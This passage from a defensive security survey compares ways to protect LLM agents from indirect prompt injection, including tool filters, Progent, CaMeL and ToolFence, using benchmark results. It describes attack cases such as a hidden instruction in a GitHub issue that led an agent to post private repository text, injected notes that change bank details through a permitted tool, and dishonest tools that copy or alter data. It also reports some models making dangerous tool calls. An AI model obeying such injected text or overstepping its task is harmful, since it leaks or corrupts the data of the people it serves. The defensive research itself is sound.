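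GitHub also keeps credentials out of the agent's container. A separate proxy holds the model provider's key and forwards the agent's requests, and another container holds the credentials for MCP servers. A hijacked agent therefore can't steal these credentials from its own container, but it can still use the model provider's key through the proxy. GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't distinguish between the agent and any other code running in the same container.

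These protections depend on the isolation beneath them. GitHub states that its higher-level guarantees may fail if the firewall, the MCP gateway, the container software, the operating system's kernel or the hardware has a flaw. Maintainers can also weaken the design by turning off the firewall or giving the agent's job direct write permission. Writes made with that permission bypass the checks on saved actions.

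### A leak through permitted tools

InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (July 2026) reported that the security company Noma had found a way to make such a workflow leak private files. The agent could read issues, post comments, and read the organisation's other repositories (the stores that hold each project's files), including private ones. Someone with no account in the organisation could post an issue containing hidden instructions. The agent then copied text from a private repository into a public comment, despite GitHub's safeguards against this.

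The workflow allowed every tool used in this attack. The agent couldn't write directly, but a separate job could post the comment, as designed. The check for access tokens doesn't help when the private text is an ordinary document. Secrecy labels would have caught the leak, because a public comment isn't cleared for data from a private repository. But GitHub Next says in its undated post that the system tracked secrecy without yet using it to block anything.

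Filtering content by how trusted its author is might have kept the issue from reaching the agent. On public repositories, GitHub by default shows agents only content from owners, members and collaborators. InfoQ doesn't report whether this filter was on. A workflow that answers questions from the public has to run with the filter off or loosened, so it needs other defences too.

The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that the researchers think the flaw can't be fixed in code and proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. Their view seems right about the model's tendency to follow instructions in an issue, but too pessimistic about the leak. GitHub says its reading tools can access only the current repository and public ones unless somebody supplies an extra credential. If the workflow had kept that default, the issue could still have misled the agent, but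 the agent would have had no private files to post.

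## Experiments on restricting agents' tools

The GitHub leak and Czapla's demonstrations show that particular attacks can work, but not how often attacks succeed or how much useful work a defence prevents. To measure both, researchers give an agent a set of ordinary tasks, put injected instructions in some of the material it reads, and count the tasks it completes and the attacks that succeed.

### How AgentDojo counts attacks and completed tasks

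*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that most of the later studies reuse. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives 144 test cases for the bank (16 tasks and nine goals) and 629 across all four settings.

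After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated inbox, calendar or bank account to see what changed. The researchers avoided using a model as the judge because the injected text might mislead it too.

They report three rates:

- Task completion without attack is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody has injected anything.
- Task completion under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
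- Attack success is the share of test cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

None of these measures means much alone. An agent that never calls a tool has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. In 2024, Command R+ achieved the attacker's goal in only 1 per cent of cases, but it also completed only 25 per cent of its ordinary tasks. GPT-4o completed 69 per cent and achieved the attacker's goal in 48 per cent of cases. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even after they start following the injected instruction.

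### The tool filter

One of the defences in the AgentDojo paper is a filter that restricts the agent's tools. Before the agent reads any data, the filter gives the model the user's request and the full list of tools, and prompts it to pick the ones the task needs. The filter then removes the rest for the whole run. Text injected into the data can't influence this choice, because the agent hasn't read it yet. If the user asks for a summary of some emails, the model might keep only the tool for reading them. An injected instruction to forward those emails then fails because the agent has no tool for sending.

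With the filter, attack success against GPT-4o fell to 7.5 per cent. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, later re-scored the published logs on 76 of the 97 tasks:

| Defence, with GPT-4o | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Classifier that looks for injected text | 7.9% | 42.1% |
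| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The classifier and the filter stopped about the same share of attacks, but the classifier raised so many false alarms that the agent completed over a third fewer tasks. The filter's small gain in completed tasks is well within the margin of error.

Debenedetti and colleagues describe several situations in which the filter can't help. The model may be unable to choose the tools in advance, for example when it has to read a to-do list to learn its task. The user may also give the agent several tasks in one conversation, and text injected during an early task can then tell the model to wait until a later task makes the tool the attack needs available. The record-keeping agent has the same weakness when it moves from reading to writing in one conversation.

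The attack may also need only the tools that the task needs, as in 17 per cent of AgentDojo's cases. If the staff member asks for a change to Ms Okafor's phone number, any sensible filter keeps `update_record`, and an injected note can make the agent use the same tool to change her bank details. Some attacks need no further tool call. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation, text in one hotel's listing may lead the model to recommend that hotel.

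### Progent's rules for each call

A defence can stop attacks that use a permitted tool only if it checks the arguments passed to that tool. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write rules based on the user's request, such as allowing Slack messages only to one named person. Ordinary code then refuses every call that no rule allows.

The model can propose new rules after each tool result, since the agent may learn something it needs for the task. A solver, a program that compares the old and new rules mathematically, checks whether the new rules allow any calls that the old ones didn't. If they do, the change needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically.

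With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another collection of injection tests, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks.

In these runs the program imitated a careless user by approving every proposed expansion, so the solver couldn't stop anything. The low rates therefore show how well the model wrote its rules even when it was reading injected text. Fewer attacks succeeded when the program refused every expansion. None succeeded on AgentDojo when a person reviewed the rules, though the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6 per cent of the updates needed approval, so the reviewer would have had few prompts to read.

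*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct rules, and because injected text could lead the update mechanism to loosen those rules. The solver addresses the second problem only if someone rejects the bad update.

Shi and colleagues also left out two of AgentDojo's attacker goals, in which injected text steers the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the listing could simply change the information in it. This is reasonable, but rules about tool calls can hardly detect these attacks, so leaving them out helps Progent's score.

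In the same study, the researchers moved AgentDojo's tools to MCP servers and added Progent to agents built with LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and to OpenHands, a ready-made agent program. Attack success fell to around 1 per cent in each. For LangChain they used middleware, as the firm would. For OpenHands they put the check in a proxy between the agent and the servers. The proxy requires no change to the agent's code, but it can't check built-in tools that don't use MCP.

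### CaMeL, ToolFence and the cost in completed tasks

CaMeL, a 2025 system, separates the plan from the data, much like the fixed plan for Ms Okafor's phone number. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads the untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks that origin before passing the value to a tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the programs use a restricted form of Python, whose exceptions and dynamic types make it difficult to give strong guarantees about how information flows.

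*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) compares the system it is named after with CaMeL and several others. In ToolFence, a model turns the user's request into permissions that specify which tool may be used, where its arguments may come from, at what stage of the task and how many times. Ordinary code checks each call against these permissions. If a call needs a permission that doesn't exist, a separate model decides whether to add it.

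Their results for AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, averaged over six styles of injected text, were as follows:

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 66.3% | 55.2% |
| Tool filter | 1.5% | 48.3% | 46.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 43.1% | 45.2% |
| ToolFence | 0.0% | 64.3% | 62.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but reduced the number of completed tasks by about a third. On a subset of 200 cases, an average run took 82 seconds with CaMeL, 10 with ToolFence and 6 with no defence. A competing system's developers reported these figures, using Qwen3-max for both of CaMeL's models. CaMeL might complete more tasks with a model that is better at writing programs.

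The tool filter also looks much worse here than it did with GPT-4o, where it caused no measurable loss. Shi and colleagues found a loss as well. The filter depends on a model to predict which tools a task needs, so the loss probably varies with the model and the prompt. The firm's programmer avoids this source of error by writing the tool lists for two fixed phases, and can test them on real cases before staff use the agent.

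ToolFence most clearly outperforms the filter when the attacker uses a tool that the task needs. The filter stopped many attacks that called an unrelated tool, but let through more of those that used the right tool and changed the recipient or destination. In a separate test on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, switching off ToolFence's checks on arguments raised attack success from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent. This supports the firm's decision to set rules for the record number, the field and the recipient as well as a list of tools for each phase.

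In the same test, the agent completed 35.8 per cent of its tasks under attack without the model that adds missing permissions, compared with 44.3 per cent with it. Attack success hardly changed.

### Newer models and the standard attack

AgentDojo's standard injected text rarely works on some models newer than GPT-4o, which was a leading model in 2024. Shi and colleagues found an attack success rate of only 6.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 with no defence. Shavit ran GPT-5.2 through 20 test cases, and it read the injected instruction every time but never followed it. This is weak evidence that the model is safe, because even with a true success rate of 14 per cent, 20 independent runs would produce no successes about one time in 20. But Shavit had no successful attacks for a defence to prevent, and he didn't test his own system live.

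*aiAuthZ* (2026) found the same when it tested a gateway that allows payments only to known payees. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash each ran 20 cases from AgentDojo's banking suite, and no attack succeeded with or without the gateway. When there was no attack, the gateway reduced task completion from 100 to 80 per cent for both models, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

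Two other results from this small test show why a zero can mislead. Fable 5 completed none of its tasks under attack, even without the gateway, so injected text could still stop the work. With the gateway on, the two models requested seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and password changes, but the gateway refused them all.

Other researchers got very different results in the same year. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran 500 attacks on each of four models, including DeepSeek-V3, in each of two agent designs. On average, 90.55 per cent of attacks succeeded when the agent chose each step as it went, and 79.05 per cent when it wrote a plan first. The models, tools and injected texts all differ from those in the AgentDojo tests, so it isn't clear which of them explains the gap. The firm shouldn't assume that a recent model makes tool restrictions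 unnecessary.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a way to test a restriction directly, even when the model resists the attack. The test program waits for the agent's first legitimate tool call and then adds the attacker's call itself, as if the model had been completely taken over. The firm could test the record-keeping agent this way by inserting a call to `update_record` during the reading phase and confirming that the executor refuses it.

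### Evidence on phases

None of these studies compares a live agent with and without phases while keeping every other defence the same, though two come close.

In Shavit's design, a model writes a plan before the agent reads any data. The plan lists the permitted tools, restricts some of their arguments and may require one step to come before another. Shavit checked recorded GPT-4o runs against different parts of the plan, and counted an attack as stopped if the check would have flagged its first harmful call.

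| What the check enforces | Attack success | Ordinary tasks with a flagged call |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | 0% |
| Permitted tools | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| Permitted tools and order | 7.3% | 28.5% |
| Permitted tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% |
| All three | 2.0% | 40.4% |

Most of the protection comes from the list of tools. Adding the required order stops only a few more attacks but interrupts many more ordinary tasks. Shavit calls the required order the weakest component relative to the useful work it prevents.

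This result doesn't transfer directly to the firm's phases, because a model generated the order for each task and legitimate runs sometimes didn't follow it. The firm's rule, "read first, then write", is simpler, and a person chose it. The recorded runs also don't show what an agent would do after a refusal. It might find another route to the attacker's goal, or recover and finish the user's task. Shavit warns that his figures therefore overstate security and understate the number of completed tasks.

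His results give more direct support for allowing `get_record` in both phases, as the firm's design also does, provided that the host controls what the agent can write and send. When he let every tool that only reads the user's own data skip the check, attack success at the harmful step didn't change, and the check interrupted fewer ordinary tasks. Letting the tool that fetches web pages skip the check as well raised attack success from 2.0 to 5.8 per cent, because a web address can carry data out. Allowing `get_record` in both phases assumes that reading alone does no harm, which would be false if the agent could open records that the staff member isn't allowed to see.

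Li, Cao and Xiao tested workflow stages on 551 proposed tool calls, 285 of which they had labelled as unauthorised, by adding one kind of check at a time. Checking the tool's name stopped 31 unauthorised calls. Checking where the arguments came from stopped another 23, checking the stage another 113, and limiting the number of uses another 113. Five unauthorised calls got through all four checks, and no legitimate calls were refused.

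The stage check looks very effective here, but the researchers deliberately added calls at the wrong stage and repeated uses of a permission that had run out to the set. The test shows that the check works on such calls, but doesn't measure how often a real attack would make one.

The firm could isolate the effect of phases itself. It would run the same cases in three versions of the record-keeping agent, with the same rules on arguments in each:

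1. The model sees all three tools from the start, and the executor runs any of them.
2. The host shows the model only the tools for the current phase, but the executor still runs all three.
3. The host shows only those tools, and the executor refuses the rest.

Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of hiding the tools, and comparing the last two would show what the execution check adds. If the model rarely calls a hidden tool, the last two will look the same in ordinary runs, and the firm will need to insert the forbidden calls as in *Bounded Agents*.

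### A dishonest tool in the permitted set

All these tests assume that no permitted tool is malicious. In *Les Dissonances*, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues tested what happens when one is.

The researchers took 66 real tools from the public collections of LangChain and LlamaIndex, another agent framework. For each tool, they built an agent that had both that tool and a dishonest one. They gave the agent ordinary tasks and recorded whether it called the dishonest tool just before or just after the real one, and whether the dishonest tool could collect or alter the real tool's data.

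| Outcome | Real tools affected, out of 66 |
|---|---|
| The agent also called the dishonest tool | 50 |
| The dishonest tool collected data | 48 |
| The dishonest tool altered data | 45 |

The 50 tools, or 75 per cent of the 66 tested, are potential victims. The study doesn't suggest that they are malicious, or estimate how many tools in the collections are. A tool counted as affected even if the attack worked in only one of five attempts. The researchers could test only tools they could set up without paid accounts or complicated outside systems, so the 66 aren't a random sample.

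The tool filter helped little. In a test with ten of the real tools, it lowered how often agents called a dishonest tool from 78 to 67 per cent when that tool ran before the real one, and from 73 to 57 per cent when it ran after. With the filter, dishonest tools that ran before the real one collected data about as often as they had without it, and those that ran after collected data more often. With so few tools, chance could explain much of the difference.

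The filter fails here because it selects tools by their descriptions, and the dishonest developer writes one of those descriptions. A tool that appears useful for the task passes the filter, and it would also pass a phase check because it would be in A(p).

More capable models were easier to exploit. Agents called the dishonest tool first in 75 per cent of attempts with GPT-4o, 58 per cent with GPT-OSS 120B and 26 per cent with Llama 4 Scout. The smallest model often misunderstood how the two tools were supposed to work together. The researchers didn't test any of the leading models of 2026.

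Suppose the firm adds an outside company's address checker to the writing phase. The agent has a legitimate reason to send the checker Ms Okafor's new address, and the company can then keep a copy. The checker can also return a different address, and the agent's call to `update_record` will still name the right record and a permitted field. The firm can catch the altered address by comparing it with what the staff member typed. That comparison doesn't stop the company from keeping a copy, so the firm has to either trust the company or do without the tool.

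### Dishonest users and the model's own overreach

AgentDojo, ASB and most of the other tests assume an honest user and measure attacks that arrive in something the agent reads. The AgentHarm benchmark instead gives the agent openly malicious tasks, such as fraud or harassment. *StepGuard* (2026) describes it as measuring whether the agent refuses these tasks or carries them out. This is mainly a test of the model's judgement. A dishonest employee would more likely ask for something that looks routine, such as a change to the wrong customer's record.

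*aiAuthZ* comes closer, testing 15 models on eight scenarios with dangerous tools available and running each scenario five times. Fable 5 never made a dangerous call. Claude Opus 4.8 made dangerous calls in four of the scenarios, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in five. The gateway treated the person making the request as someone other than the agent's owner, and refused all of these calls. *aiAuthZ* points out that a policy denying a tool will obviously block it, and that the useful result is the identical outcome for every model. But the gateway doesn't stop owners from misusing tools they are allowed to use, which is the harder case for the firm.

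None of these benchmarks measures how often a model goes beyond its task when nobody has misled it. Li, Cao and Xiao classed 39 of their 551 proposed calls as model errors and excluded them from both rates. Alam and colleagues came closer in their study of undocumented parameters, but they prompted models to take actions that only those parameters could perform. The firm will learn more about mistakes by counting, in its own records, how often the execution check refuses a call in a case with no sign of an attack.

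### Attackers who adapt

A low attack success rate applies only to the attacks tested. Debenedetti and colleagues found that changing only the wording of the injected text, while keeping the attacker's goals the same, raised the success rate against GPT-4o from under 4 per cent to around 50 per cent. A defence tested only against the weaker wordings will therefore look excellent. For this reason, they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks aimed at a particular defence, and argued against treating it as a fixed set of tests.

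Few of the later studies have followed that suggestion. Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of attack aimed at Progent's updates, including an automated search for effective text, and found only a slight rise in successful attacks. Shavit didn't test attacks that target his system.

A defence's results can depend heavily on the benchmark. ToolFence and CaMeL both stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but on AgentLAB, a benchmark of longer attacks, with Qwen3-max, 29.4 per cent of attacks succeeded against ToolFence and 35.2 per cent against CaMeL. An automated attacker improves AgentLAB's attacks over many attempts before the test, without adjusting them to the defence, and spreads each one across several records that the agent reads during a long task.
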